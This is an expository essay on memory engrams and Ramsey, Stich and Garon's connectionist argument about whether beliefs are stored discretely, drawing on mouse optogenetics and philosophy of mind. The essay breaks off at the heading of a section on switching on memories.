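# Memory engrams and whether human beliefs are stored discretely

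## Standing beliefs, connection weights and memory traces

An engram is the lasting physical change that an experience leaves in the brain and that later makes recall possible. Neuroscientists study engrams mainly in mice, by marking the neurons that are active while an animal learns and then switching those neurons on or off. Philosophers ask whether each human belief corresponds to something in the brain that a person can gain, lose or use separately from other beliefs. Engram research bears on this question because a memory appears to draw on many cells at once, and one cell may contribute to many memories.

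Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) argued in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology* that if human memory works like a certain kind of artificial neural network, then beliefs, as common sense conceives them, do not exist. They thought it was too early to tell whether human memory does work that way. Decades of memory research now bear on that question, though most of it was not about belief.

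### Standing beliefs and occurrent thoughts

Most adults have believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials, though few are thinking about it at any given moment (the example comes from Ramsey and colleagues). Philosophers call such a belief a standing, or dispositional, belief, and they call a thought now passing through the mind an occurrent thought. A standing belief coexists with a vast number of others and survives a night's sleep, while an occurrent thought is over in seconds.

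The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) sets out a common picture of how standing and occurrent beliefs relate, which treats memory as a warehouse. A person has a standing belief as long as a representation with the right content is in storage, and has the occurrent belief while that representation is out of storage and in use. This picture assumes that there is a stored item for each belief, which is easy to miss because the picture seems natural. The study of networks and brains has put that assumption in doubt.

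### Where a network and a brain keep what they have learned

An artificial neural network consists of simple units with connections between them. At any moment each unit has a level of activation, and each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit affects another. To get the activation of a unit, the computer multiplies each incoming activation by the weight of its connection, adds up the results together with a constant called the bias, and puts the total through a simple function. In symbols, the activation of unit *j* is

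*a*ⱼ = *f*(Σᵢ *w*ᵢⱼ*a*ᵢ + *b*ⱼ),

where *w*ᵢⱼ is the weight of the connection from unit *i*, *b*ⱼ is the bias and *f* is the function. A training procedure presents examples, compares the output with the right answer, and adjusts the weights and biases a little to reduce the error. After training, the activations from the last example vanish with the next input. The weights and biases stay as they are, so whatever the network has learned must lie there.

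A pattern of activation is therefore something like an occurrent thought. It cannot be a standing belief, as Ramsey and colleagues pointed out, because a network has at most one such pattern at a time, while a person has many standing beliefs at once. If a network has anything like the long-held belief about kangaroos, it must be in the connections.

Brains also seem to keep what they learn in connections. Neurons signal to one another across junctions called synapses, many of which sit on dendritic spines, tiny protrusions on the branches where a neuron receives its input. Most neuroscientists think that learning strengthens the synapses between neurons that are active together, making the same group more likely to fire together again. *Memory engrams* (Josselyn and Tonegawa, 2020), a review of the rodent evidence, reports that neurons in an engram have stronger synapses and more densely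 packed spines, and that they connect preferentially to engram neurons further along the pathway. Of the eligible neurons in a region, those that are more excitable (fire more readily) at the time of learning are more likely to become part of the engram.

Synaptic strength is the closest thing in a brain to a connection weight, but the two are only loosely similar. A weight is a single number that a programmer can read, whereas learning in a brain changes synapses, dendritic spines, and the excitability and chemistry of cells over different timescales, and no one can yet read the result.

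### The engram

The idea that experience leaves a mark goes back at least to Plato, who compared memories to the impressions that a seal ring leaves in wax (De Brigard, 2020, *The explanatory indispensability of memory traces*). Richard Semon, a German zoologist who turned to the theory of memory, introduced the word "engram" in 1904 for the "enduring though primarily latent modifications" that a stimulus produces in living tissue. He also coined "ecphory" for the process by which a cue activates a latent engram. He declined to guess at the physical nature of the change, calling the attempt hopeless given what biologists then knew.

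Karl Lashley, an American psychologist, searched for the engram by training rats to run a maze, removing pieces of cortex of different sizes from different places, and testing whether the animals still knew the route. The rats did worse the more cortex he removed, regardless of its location. After more than thirty years, he declared the engram elusive. Josselyn and Tonegawa give two reasons not to treat this as proof that memories have no particular location. A rat can solve a well-learned maze in several ways, so losing one region may not affect its performance, and Lashley may have been cutting in the wrong part of the brain for that kind of memory.

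Later researchers built on the theory of his student Donald Hebb, who proposed that cells active together during an experience strengthen their connections to one another and form a "cell assembly". Activating some of its cells could then reactivate the rest, and destroying some would weaken the memory without erasing it.

Some philosophers doubted that remembering requires a trace. Norman Malcolm argued in 1977 that "I know because I saw it happen" is a perfectly good causal explanation of someone's remembering that a boat capsized, even though it mentions nothing between the seeing and the remembering. De Brigard replies that if two people saw the boat capsize and only one of them remembers it, what they saw cannot explain the difference, so something that happened afterwards must. Experimenters can interfere with what happens afterwards. In 1963, Flexner and colleagues impaired recently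 formed memories in mice by injecting a drug that blocks protein production. The reply is good, but it leaves the form of the trace open, because a change spread across the whole brain would satisfy it as well as a local one.

In *Engrams as Mental Files*, Andonovski uses four properties that Sheena Josselyn and colleagues proposed in 2015 to determine what counts as an engram. A mouse that has received a shock in a particular box can serve as an example.

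- The engram depends on an experience. It is a lasting change in the mouse's brain that came about because of the shock in that box.
- It carries information about the experience, so that what the animal later recalls matches what happened.
- It can lie dormant. Between the shock and the next visit to the box the change persists although the animal is not recalling anything.
- The animal can express it in behaviour. Given a suitable cue, such as the sight of the box, the mouse freezes, which is what frightened mice do.

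Dormancy links the engram to the standing belief, since both must last while nothing is using them. On this account, an engram is what the brain must contain for a cue to produce a memory, rather than the memory itself.

None of the four properties requires an engram to have neurons of its own. Josselyn and Tonegawa define engram cells as neurons that a learning experience activates and changes, and that become active again when part of the original situation returns. They state that these cells may or may not be critical to other memories too. They call the engram cells within one brain region an ensemble, and the connected ensembles across the brain an engram complex. For the mouse in the box, ensembles in the hippocampus and the neighbouring entorhinal cortex may represent the place, and ensembles in the amygdala may represent the fear.

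The concept of the engram is less settled than its definitions suggest. Robins, in *Memory Traces and Engrams*, distinguishes three concepts of the engram in current neuroscience, only one of which matches what philosophers have meant by a memory trace. Mace, O'Sullivan and Wilson (2026), in *Reductionism in Engram Neuroscience*, regard the engram as a hypothetical construct. They reject the usual image of a stable physical thing in favor of a recurring pattern of cause and effect that different physical parts could carry out. On their view, a memory could persist while the cells that support it change, which matters for any attempt to find a belief by finding its cells.

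### Tagging the neurons of a memory

Modern engram research relies on marking neurons that were active at a chosen time. Highly active neurons switch on certain genes, including *c-fos* and *Arc*. The products of these genes fade within hours, so researchers use the genes to trigger a longer-lasting label.

In a well-known experiment that Josselyn and Tonegawa describe, Susumu Tonegawa's laboratory bred mice in which activity of *c-fos* leads a neuron to make a switch protein. The researchers then injected a virus into the dentate gyrus, a part of the hippocampus. The virus carried a gene that the switch protein turns on, which encodes channelrhodopsin-2, a protein that excites a neuron under blue light. Doxycycline, an antibiotic in the animals' food, blocks the switch, so active neurons are not labeled with channelrhodopsin-2 while a mouse eats the drug.

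For five days the mice, still on the drug, explored box A while an optical fibre delivered light to the dentate gyrus. The researchers then withdrew the drug for two days and gave the mice shocks in a different box, B. Neurons active in this period made the light-sensitive protein. The researchers put the drug back in the food to stop further labelling, returned the mice to box A, where nothing bad had ever happened to them, and turned on the light. Control mice had a fluorescent marker in their neurons but no light-sensitive protein. Only the mice with the light-sensitive protein froze when the light came on, so activating the labelled neurons was enough to bring out the learned fear without any natural reminder.

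In the reverse test, researchers silence or kill the neurons after learning and check whether the usual cue still triggers the memory, to see if those neurons are necessary. One way to silence them is with a protein that makes light inhibit a neuron instead of exciting it.

What such a test can show depends on how long the labelling lasts. In the mouse study *Restoring access to long-term social recognition memories disrupted by sleep deprivation* (2026), the researchers withdrew doxycycline 24 hours before the animals met an unfamiliar mouse. In that time, the label can also mark cells whose activity had nothing to do with the meeting. A newer tool shortens the labelling window to minutes. In *Deconstruction of a memory engram reveals distinct ensembles recruited at learning* (2026), researchers labelled neurons in another part of the hippocampus for five minutes, starting at the first shock.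 They compared these mice with two other groups under the same light, one with no labelling and one labelled for five minutes in a different box without shocks. Only the mice labelled during the shock session froze more.

Switching on the labelled neurons with light may work more like a strong cue than a replay of the memory. Jou, Hurtado and colleagues (2025), in *Optogenetic stimulation of memory-tagged neurons elicits endogenous patterns of neural activity*, recorded from the mouse hippocampus during such stimulation and found that unlabelled cells changed their firing as well. The network as a whole kept its usual relations between cells and did not simply take on the pattern that the light imposed. Even when stimulation brings out the behaviour, this does not show that the labelled cells contain the whole memory.

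### Memory for events and memory for facts

The mice in these experiments learn from a particular episode, but most human beliefs are not about episodes in the believer's life. Psychologists call memory of particular events episodic and memory of facts and meanings semantic. Remembering this morning's conversation is episodic, while remembering that Descartes died in Sweden (an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Memory*) is semantic. Knowing that kangaroos are marsupials is also semantic, and few people could say what day they learned it.

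Clive Wearing, whose case appears in *Is episodic-like memory like episodic memory?* (2024), lost his hippocampus to a viral infection. He can no longer recall events from his past, but his general knowledge is largely intact. Applying evidence about engrams in the hippocampus to standing beliefs therefore requires a further argument.

### Distributed, superposed and discrete storage

Discussions of belief and the brain often conflate the claims that storage is distributed, that it is superposed, and that stored items are not functionally discrete.

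Storage is distributed when one item takes up many cells or connections. A text file on a hard disk is often split into fragments at scattered addresses, which makes it hard to locate in the disk's raw contents, but the user can still delete it without losing anything else. Ramsey and colleagues discuss almost the same case, in which single sentences are scattered through a computer's memory. They agree that each sentence is discrete because someone who knew the system well enough could erase it without affecting the others. So distributed storage alone doesn't rule out separate beliefs.

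Superposed storage is a stronger condition, which requires many items to occupy the same cells or connections. Many neural networks meet it, because each new item adjusts weights that already serve older ones, and no part of the network belongs to one item only. The disk does not, since each fragment belongs to one file. Robert Hooke's seventeenth-century picture of the brain also fails the condition, because he imagined every idea as a small body in a place that no other idea could share.

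Items are functionally discrete, regardless of where they are stored, if a person can gain or lose one without the others and if one can be active while another is inactive. Ramsey and colleagues treat functional discreteness as one part of propositional modularity, a broader claim about beliefs that they attribute to common sense.

Items stored in superposition can still be functionally discrete, as a very small network shows. Suppose the network has two inputs, two weights and one output, which is the first input times the first weight plus the second input times the second weight. It has to store two items: the output 4 for the inputs (1, 1), and the output 2 for the inputs (1, −1). Weights of 3 and 1 store both items, since 3 + 1 = 4 and 3 − 1 = 2. The pair (3, 1) is the sum of (2, 2), which stores the first item, and (1, −1), which stores the second. If we subtract (1, −1), the weights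 become 2 and 2, and the network still outputs 4 for the first pair of inputs but now outputs 0 for the second. This removes the second item and leaves the first intact, although both items used both weights. Even before the deletion, the second item contributed nothing to the output for (1, 1), since 1 − 1 = 0.

The subtraction leaves the other item intact because the two input patterns do not overlap, meaning that multiplying them entry by entry and adding the products gives zero. If the patterns overlapped, the same subtraction would disturb the other item, and one would have to search for a change that spares it. Once such a network holds more items than it has weights, at least some items cannot be removed without altering the answer to another. For networks with intermediate layers, there is no general guarantee that an item can or cannot be removed separately. Whether superposed items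 are discrete therefore depends on how much they overlap and how full the store is, and has to be checked case by case.

An analogy from Mace and colleagues fits brains better than arithmetic does. A drummer can play in both a rock band and a jazz quartet, but they are still two groups, and the quartet can break up while the band continues. A neuron may likewise belong to the ensembles for two memories. Finding such a neuron would show that the memories are not physically separate, but not whether an animal or a person could lose one and keep the other.

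## The argument that distributed storage leaves no room for beliefs, applied to brains

Ramsey and colleagues built their argument on the common-sense assumption that a person can lose one belief and keep the rest. They described a kind of neural network in which, they argued, no stored item can be gained or lost on its own. They claimed only that if human memory works like such a network, nobody has beliefs. Evidence that the brain spreads each memory over cells that also store other memories may seem to show that human memory does work this way, which would mean that people have no beliefs.

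### When a false theory means that something does not exist

Eliminativism about beliefs is the view that beliefs, as common sense conceives them, do not exist. Its best-known defender before 1990 was the philosopher Paul Churchland. In *Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes*, Churchland (1981) treated the everyday practice of explaining what people do by their beliefs and desires as an empirical theory, which philosophers call folk psychology. He argued that this theory could be as wrong as the belief, once thought obvious, that the starry heavens turn once a day.

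A theory can be badly wrong about something that exists. Ptolemy was wrong about how the planets move, but no one infers that his planets were unreal. Scientists of the late eighteenth century explained heat by caloric, an elastic fluid that was supposed to permeate all bodies. But when physicists came to explain heat by the motion of molecules, nothing in the new theory resembled the fluid, so they concluded that caloric did not exist. Ramsey and colleagues call the change in astronomy ontologically conservative and the change in the theory of heat ontologically radical. They admit that no general rule separates the two. Someone has to judge whether anything in the new theory is similar enough to the old thing to be identified with it.

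Philosophers disagree widely about how much of the common-sense view of belief can be wrong before we should say that beliefs don't exist. Ramsey and colleagues quote William Lycan, who was willing to give up large parts of that view and still say that the word "belief" refers to something real. They reply that by this standard phlogiston, which chemists once used to explain burning, would also exist, since one could say that it was oxygen all along.

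### Propositional modularity

Anyone arguing that a theory of memory contains nothing resembling a belief must first say what a belief has to be like. Ramsey and colleagues answer with propositional modularity, the claim that beliefs are functionally discrete, have meaning, and cause other beliefs and behaviour. They support it with three brief stories about how people ordinarily talk.

Henry wakes from a nap and has completely forgotten that the car keys are in the refrigerator, but he has forgotten nothing else. Nobody finds this description puzzling, which suggests that people ordinarily think a belief can be gained or lost on its own. A belief may still need many others in the background, since someone who knew nothing of cars or refrigerators could not have Henry's. Learning where the keys are may also lead Henry to further beliefs, such as that they are not in his jacket, but he may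 fail to draw such conclusions and even go on searching the bedroom.

Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, points out that even this is too strong. In her version, when Henry forgets that he has unplugged the phone, he also stops believing that he has unplugged something and that nobody can reach him by phone. Common sense counts these as separate beliefs, so strictly speaking, beliefs come and go in small clusters. Egan still grants that common sense is committed to something like propositional modularity. A memory in the brain is therefore discrete enough if it can disappear without taking unrelated memories with it.

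In the second story, Alice goes to her office. She wanted to send some e-mail and believed she could do so there. She also wanted to talk to her research assistant and believed he would be in. Either desire, together with the matching belief, could have led her to go, or both could have. Common sense holds that there is a fact about which did. She may have gone only to see the assistant, even though the e-mail would have been reason enough if he had been away.

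Inspector Clouseau's case is about inference. The butler tells him that he spent the evening at the village hotel and took the morning train back. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train is out of service, so he concludes that the butler is lying. He may have inferred this from his belief about the hotel, his belief about the train, or both. Common sense again assumes that there is usually a fact about which beliefs he used, and that a belief he has held for years may have played no part this time.

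The Alice and Clouseau examples require more of a memory system than the Henry example does. A system could satisfy the Henry example but not the Clouseau example if someone could delete one item cleanly, but the system still used all its items together whenever it produced an answer.

The argument also relies on the part of propositional modularity that concerns meaning. If a woman believes that the train will be late whenever there is snow in the mountains, and she learns that there is snow, she will normally conclude that the train will be late. We can predict this from the content of her beliefs alone. Common sense therefore treats everyone who shares a belief as alike in a way that supports general predictions, however much they differ otherwise.

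Most psychological models of memory before neural networks fitted this picture. In Allan Collins and Ross Quillian's semantic networks, each proposition has its own node, with labelled links to the concepts it involves. A researcher can delete one node without changing the others. Retrieval works by activation spreading along the links. It may never reach the node for "cats have paws", for example, and the researcher can check which propositions it did reach.

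### Which networks the argument concerns

Ramsey and colleagues did not direct their argument at every neural network. In some networks a designer assigns one unit to dogs and another to fur, and a strong connection between the two can count as the stored proposition that dogs have fur. Such a network has beliefs in separate places, or something near enough. The argument concerns models that meet three conditions:

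- Storage is widely distributed over the connection weights and biases.
- The hidden units, which lie between input and output, do not individually stand for anything recognisable, such as fur.
- The model is a theory of how the mind works, not merely of the hardware on which it runs.

The last condition matters a great deal for brains, because the argument applies only if the neural network is itself the right psychological theory and replaces the theory that the mind stores sentences. If the mind is like a program that stores and manipulates sentences, and the network is the machinery running it, then the program contains beliefs, however tangled the machinery is.

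### Network A and Network B

To show what such a model might look like, Ramsey and colleagues trained a small network, Network A, to classify sixteen sentences about dogs, cats and fish as true or false. Ten of the sentences are true and six are false. The network has sixteen input units, four hidden units and one output unit. Each sentence enters as sixteen ones and zeros, eight for the animal and eight for the feature.

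| Sentence | Animal | Feature | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs have fur | 11000011 | 00001111 | true |
| Cats have fur | 11001100 | 00001111 | true |
| Dogs have legs | 11000011 | 00111100 | true |
| Fish have legs | 11110000 | 00111100 | false |
| Fish have eggs (Network B only) | 11110000 | 11001000 | true |

Backpropagation, a standard training procedure, adjusted the weights and biases until the output was above 0.9 for every true sentence and below 0.1 for every false one. If each unit connects to every unit in the next layer, there are 68 weights and 5 biases, and these 73 numbers contain everything the network has learned.

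The network also correctly accepted "cats have legs" and rejected "cats have scales", neither of which was in its training set. This is partly because the codes for "dogs have legs" and "cats have legs" share their last eight digits, so the weights that give the right answer for dogs also affect the answer for cats. This overlap helps the network generalise, but it also makes it hard to say where in the network either sentence is stored.

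Network B learned the same sixteen sentences as Network A, plus "fish have eggs". In a semantic network, one could point to the extra node. Ramsey and colleagues found differences throughout the two networks but could not identify any of them as the added sentence. Some of the differences may have had nothing to do with fish eggs, because networks that start from different random weights usually end up with different weights even after identical training. Retraining a single network is a fairer test. Stich's *From connectionism to eliminativism* had described such a case two years earlier, in which a network that used to answer yes to "Did the hippie touch the debutante?" learns to answer no. A model that stores sentences would add a "not". In the network, weights change throughout, and generally no stable group of units represents the proposition both before and after retraining.

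Ramsey and colleagues drew three conclusions from their networks. One is that no part of Network A stores any single proposition. Many weights, biases and hidden units contribute to every answer, and each contributes to many answers. This conclusion is the best supported of the three, at least for parts one could find by inspecting the network.

They also concluded that it makes no sense to ask which stored proposition was active when the network gave an answer. If so, a question like the one about Clouseau's inference would have no answer. Network A is weak support for this claim because it takes in one sentence and gives one verdict, never inferring one sentence from others. A network that moved from premises to a conclusion in steps would better test whether one of Clouseau's two beliefs can be active without the other.

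The last conclusion that Ramsey and colleagues drew is about different networks that "know" that dogs have fur. One could train any number of these, with a few more or a few fewer other sentences, and they would share no feature that a network theorist could describe and use in a general law. The paper calls them "a chaotically disjunctive set". In common-sense psychology, by contrast, people who believe that dogs have fur are a real psychological kind. Jerry Fodor, one of the best-known defenders of beliefs, suggested this way of putting the conflict. The networks do all answer "true" when given the sentence about dogs, and Ramsey and colleagues went on to discuss the objection that this shared tendency could be the belief.

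### Hidden codes, activation patterns and dispositions

Some critics dismissed Networks A and B as toys. They doubted that such a network could grow to thousands of propositions, and they noted that Henry can learn where the keys are from being told once, while the network would need extensive retraining. Ramsey and colleagues replied that they did not have to defend the networks as models of memory, because they claimed only that if human memory works this way, people have no beliefs. That claim holds even if human memory works differently. The reply is fair, but anyone who goes further and concludes that people have no beliefs must explain how Henry learns a single fact so easily.

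A more serious objection is that Network A may store its propositions discretely in a way that nobody has noticed. Its weights might be like the computer memory in which sentences are scattered but can still be erased one by one. Ramsey and colleagues conceded that they had no argument that came close to ruling this out, and that the discovery of such a hidden code would "seriously" undermine their argument. But they thought critics had to show that such a code was likely, not merely possible.

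In 1990 it was reasonable to put the burden of proof there, since nobody had given a good reason to expect a code. But the concession means that the argument can't rest on how tangled the weights look, because a discrete code could look tangled too. Likewise, a brain in which every neuron contributes to many memories could still store them discretely. Finding out whether stored items are discrete requires trying to change one and seeing what happens to the others.

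Two other objections involved specific candidates for the belief. One candidate was the pattern of activation in the hidden units. When Network A receives "dogs have fur", its four hidden units take the values 21, 75, 73 and 12. These values define a point in four-dimensional space, and each sentence has its own point. The points are discrete, but activation patterns are too short-lived to be standing beliefs, and the network has only one at a time.

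The other candidate was a disposition, an idea that Ramsey and colleagues credit to Ned Block and Frank Jackson. A sugar cube is soluble even with no water nearby. Likewise, Network A has a lasting tendency to produce the pattern 21, 75, 73, 12 whenever it receives "dogs have fur", and it can have many such tendencies at once. Ramsey and colleagues agreed that these dispositions last, but denied that they are separate causes, because they all depend on the same weights. When the network responds to one sentence, they saw no sense in saying that its disposition for a second sentence contributed and its disposition for a third did not. Clouseau's beliefs about the hotel and the train are supposed to differ in this way.

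This reply depends on Clouseau's test. If common sense required only a lasting tendency to judge that dogs have fur, Network A would meet the requirement. Egan adds that the rival theory, on which the mind stores sentences, also has trouble here, because a mind does not have enough room to store everything a person believes, such as that elephants are heavier than teacups. Its defenders therefore say that people store some sentences and are merely disposed to arrive at the rest, but they have not explained how a belief that exists only as a disposition plays a part in reasoning. The theory works well for Clouseau's case only if both of his beliefs are actually stored.

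### From the networks to people

The argument was about people from the beginning. All of its examples of belief are human, and in the final paragraph Ramsey and colleagues consider what would follow if such networks turned out to give "the best accounts of human belief and memory". Networks A and B were only illustrations. In a history of eliminativism in *Method Before Ontology*, Tümkaya (2026) notes that Ramsey and colleagues, unlike Churchland, left open whether the human mind works like these networks.

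Applying the argument to brains therefore does not extend it to a new subject. It fills in the part that Ramsey and colleagues left open. The parity argument does this by holding that if distributed storage rules out beliefs in networks, it rules them out in brains too. Written out for people, it runs:

1. To have a standing belief, a person must have a lasting state that is functionally discrete and has the content of that belief.
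2. A memory system with distributed, superposed storage contains no such states.
3. Human long-term memory is a system with distributed, superposed storage.
4. Therefore people have no standing beliefs.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but it is narrower than the slogan that there are no beliefs, because it does not rule out occurrent thoughts. Someone could still be thinking right now that kangaroos are marsupials, though she would not have believed it during the years when she never thought about it.

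The first two premises are worded for a person, but they apply equally to a network. Someone who uses them to deny that a network has beliefs cannot exempt people merely because people are made of neurons. They would have to show that the brain stores things differently, which means denying premise 3.

The argument works only if a single sense of "superposed" makes both premises 2 and 3 true, but it risks using the word in two senses. In the weaker sense, memories merely share some cells or connections. Premise 3 is then easier to support, but premise 2 is false, since even a network with two weights can hold two superposed items and lose one without affecting the other. In the stronger sense, memories share so much that changing one always disturbs unrelated ones. This makes premise 2 more plausible, but evidence of shared neurons no longer establishes premise 3.

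A second difficulty is that the argument requires the network to be a theory of the mind and not of its hardware, and neurons and synapses may be hardware. William Ramsey's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Eliminative Materialism*, describes an objection of this kind from Zenon Pylyshyn, who thinks that looking for beliefs in the wiring of the brain is as mistaken as looking for a computer program's symbols in the details of the circuits. Egan likewise presumes that no belief has its own functionally discrete piece of neural machinery. She does not regard this as a problem for beliefs, because nobody expects the items in any psychological theory to have such pieces.

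An eliminativist can reply that the computer comparison assumes too much. Engineers know that a computer program has separate symbols because they wrote it. With a brain, someone has to find the level at which beliefs are separate, not just say that there might be one. This reply is sound, but an eliminativist who asserts that people have no beliefs still needs a reason to think that the brain has no hidden code in which beliefs are separate.

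### Four responses

Since the argument is valid, anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. That leaves four responses.

Some will accept the conclusion, but what they are accepting depends on what they take eliminativism to be, which is still in dispute. Ramsey treats it as a claim about what exists, so accepting it means saying that there are no beliefs, just as there are no demons. Tümkaya argues that its founders were mainly proposing a method of revising or retiring psychological concepts when successful science calls for it, and drawing conclusions about existence afterwards. On his reading, a neuroscientist could stop using the concept of belief without first proving that beliefs are unreal.

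Others deny premise 1 and say that a belief does not need a discrete state behind it. Fodor's own test for beliefs, quoted in Stich's *Narrow Content Meets Fat Syntax* (2011), appears to leave room for this. It requires a psychological theory to posit states that have meaning, have causal powers, and largely fit the generalisations of common sense, but it does not mention how those states are stored. The last condition might still require discreteness if the generalisations of common sense include the ones about Alice and Clouseau. Most of the philosophical replies to the 1990 paper dispute premise 1 or the reasoning behind it.

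One can also deny premise 2 and hold that memories can share connections and still be functionally discrete. Being able to remove or change one memory without affecting unrelated ones would be evidence for this. Ramsey and colleagues would have to take such evidence seriously because of their concession about hidden codes.

The last option is to deny premise 3. One could do so with neuroscientific evidence that different memories have different cells, or by arguing backwards from the fact that people have beliefs. Ramsey and colleagues expected Fodor and Pylyshyn to welcome their conditional because it permits the second argument. Fodor and Pylyshyn's *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* describes the weights of a network as its only form of memory. If weights of that kind leave no room for beliefs, and people plainly have beliefs, then the human mind is not such a network. *Belief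 and cognitive architecture* (1992) describes Fodor as defending beliefs on the ground that thinking is the manipulation of symbols, and Stich and Ramsey as drawing support for eliminativism from certain neural networks.

### The case for accepting the conclusion

Few people can take seriously the idea that they have no beliefs. The case for it is stronger than one might expect, though the most familiar arguments are not the best ones.

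Churchland gave three general reasons to distrust folk psychology. First, it explains very little about sleep, mental illness, differences in intelligence, or how memory finds the relevant item so quickly. Second, it has hardly improved since the time of Sophocles. Third, it has particular difficulty with learning, which it describes as acquiring and storing beliefs, although infants and animals learn without language and people must learn how to form beliefs in the first place. Eliminativists often add that other folk theories, such as those about motion and disease, turned out to be badly wrong.

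These reasons show at most that folk psychology is incomplete. A theory can fail to explain why people sleep and still correctly explain why Alice went to the office. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defenders of folk psychology have made this point, and they also deny that the theory is stagnant, because it has inspired productive research in psychology. The record of other folk theories is a reason for caution, but it does not show which part of folk psychology is false.

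The argument from storage targets one common-sense assumption about memory, that each belief is stored as a separate item. This could easily be a mistake. The assumption comes naturally because people state their beliefs one sentence at a time, but separate answers are poor evidence of separate storage. Network A also answers one sentence at a time, and nobody has found a separate stored item in it for each sentence. The network also weakens a common defence of beliefs, that nobody can imagine how a psychological theory could do without them. Although it is a very small model, it shows how a system might answer questions correctly from a store that is not a list of propositions.

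Introspection does not help much against this argument. A woman who notices herself thinking that kangaroos are marsupials is aware of an occurrent thought, which the argument allows, but not of how her memory kept the information overnight. Churchland went further and held that people describe even their present thoughts in terms of folk psychology, so these descriptions cannot be independent evidence for it. *Neural Representation and Neural Computation* (1990) adds that an inborn picture of one's own mind only had to evolve to be good enough for survival, and may be false.

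Everyday success in predicting what people will do is better evidence for beliefs. If Alice says she believes the meeting is at three, she will probably turn up at three. Eliminativists reply that false theories can predict well too. In the 1988 piece, Stich recalls that the theory of caloric gave increasingly accurate predictions for years, and that Sadi Carnot still relied on it when he formulated the second law of thermodynamics. Eliminativists can also grant that Alice has information about the meeting somewhere in her memory and that it affects what she does, but they deny that this information is a separate state that could have been active or inactive by itself.

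Many philosophers have objected that eliminativism refutes itself, because nobody can assert that there are no beliefs without believing it. Eliminativists answer that this assumes the folk account of assertion they reject, in which asserting something requires a belief. If eliminativism is right, people have always made assertions by some other means. This reply defeats the simple form of the objection, but eliminativists still have to explain what assertion is.

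If the conclusion were true, much of ordinary life could go on as before, with people still learning facts, answering questions and keeping appointments. The greatest loss would be answers to questions about which belief a person acted on or reasoned from, as in the Alice and Clouseau examples. Courts sometimes have to decide whether an employer dismissed a woman because he believed her work was poor or because he believed she was pregnant. If his memory had no separate states for the two beliefs, there might be no fact about which one led him to dismiss her, unless he had consciously thought about only one of them.

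The example of Henry is the main weakness in this case, because people do seem to learn single facts from a single sentence, and to forget one thing while remembering others of the same kind. An eliminativist can reply that this only appears to happen, and that each change slightly alters many other things. That is possible, but someone would have to test this claim about human memory. Until then, the case shows only that common sense could be wrong about whether beliefs are discrete.

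### Why parity alone does not settle the matter

Ramsey and colleagues quote John Haugeland's remark that one man's ponens is another man's tollens. Two people can accept "if P, then Q" and reason correctly to opposite conclusions. One accepts P and infers Q (modus ponens), while the other rejects Q and infers that P is false (modus tollens).

The parity argument can be used in the same two ways. If brains and networks store information in the same way in every respect that matters, the objection from distributed storage either succeeds against both or fails against both. An eliminativist will say that it succeeds, so neither people nor networks have standing beliefs. Someone who is more confident that people have beliefs than that premises 1 and 2 are true will say that it fails. Parity does not show which of them is right.

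The second answer also does not show that networks have beliefs. If the objection fails, distributed storage does not prevent a network from having beliefs, but the network might lack them for other reasons. Propositional modularity also requires that a belief have meaning. Only a table that the researchers drew up connects the digits 11000011 in Network A with dogs, whereas a person who believes that dogs have fur has usually met a dog.

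The assumption that brains and networks store information alike could also be false. If each human memory has its own cells, the objection might succeed against Network A but not against people. Of the three premises, the one about how human memory is stored can be tested most directly, because researchers can mark the neurons active during two different experiences and count how many were active in both.

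## The view that each memory has its own trace in the brain

In at least one part of the mouse brain, different experiences activate largely different neurons. Liu, Ramirez and colleagues labelled the cells of the dentate gyrus that were active while mice explored one box (*Optogenetic stimulation of a hippocampal engram activates fear memory recall*, 2012). They then gave the mice shocks in another box and checked which cells were active there. No more cells were active in both boxes than expected by chance. Results like this are the best reason to reject premise 3 of the parity argument, that human long-term memory has distributed, superposed storage. Ramirez, Tonegawa and Liu wrote that neuroscience was reaching a point where "discrete memories can be identified and manipulated" (*Identification and optogenetic manipulation of memory engrams in the hippocampus*, 2014).

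Even if memories overlap only by chance, they still share some cells. Liu and colleagues cite earlier work in which 2 to 4 percent of the main cells of the dentate gyrus were active in any one setting. If two settings each activate 3 percent of the cells independently, they share 3 percent of 3 percent, or 0.09 percent of all the cells. At 3 percent each, at most 33 settings could have cells of their own, so a mouse that remembered hundreds of places would have to reuse the same cells many times. Physical separateness, in which each memory has cells that it shares with no other, is therefore not a realistic claim even in the dentate gyrus.

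A better version of the view is that memories depend on groups of cells that differ enough for an animal to lose or recall one memory without the others. Four experiments published between 2009 and 2015 made this plausible.

### Killing the neurons of a fear memory

In *Selective erasure of a fear memory* (2009), Jin-Hee Han, Sheena Josselyn and others removed a memory from mice by killing selected neurons. The mice had learned that a tone came before a shock, and they froze when they heard the tone. This kind of learning depends on the lateral amygdala.

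To choose in advance which neurons would take part in the memory, the researchers used a virus to raise the level of CREB, a protein that switches other genes on, in a small portion of amygdala neurons. Extra CREB makes a neuron more excitable. *Continuing the search for the engram* (Josselyn, 2010) reports that these neurons were three times more likely than their neighbours to be active during training or a later memory test.

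The researchers killed these neurons with diphtheria toxin, which does not harm mouse cells because they lack a working receptor for it. The mice carried a dormant gene for the monkey version of the receptor, and the virus that raised CREB also turned this gene on. An injection of toxin after training therefore killed only the infected neurons.

The mice now froze little when they heard the tone, and the memory had not come back 2, 5 or 12 days later. Other mice received a virus that turned on the receptor gene without raising CREB, so the toxin killed a similar number of neurons at random. Those mice kept their fear, which means the amount of damage did not explain the loss. The mice that had lost the memory learned to fear the tone again when they were retrained, so the amygdala still worked. When the researchers raised CREB only after training, killing the neurons left the memory intact,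 presumably because it had already formed in other cells.

Lashley had found that the amount of cortex he removed mattered, wherever he removed it from, but in this experiment the choice of cells mattered rather than their number. However, Josselyn thinks the memory probably extended to more neurons in the amygdala and elsewhere, and raising CREB may have concentrated it in fewer cells than usual.

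The experiment also doesn't show that an animal can lose one memory and keep the rest, as Henry does when he forgets where his keys are but keeps everything else he had learned. The mice in Josselyn's account had been trained to fear only one thing. They could still learn afterwards, which shows that the tissue still worked, but not that an older memory sharing some of the same cells would have survived. A test of that would have to teach a mouse two things, kill the cells for one of them and check whether it still remembers the other.

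### Switching on a memory and attaching a false one

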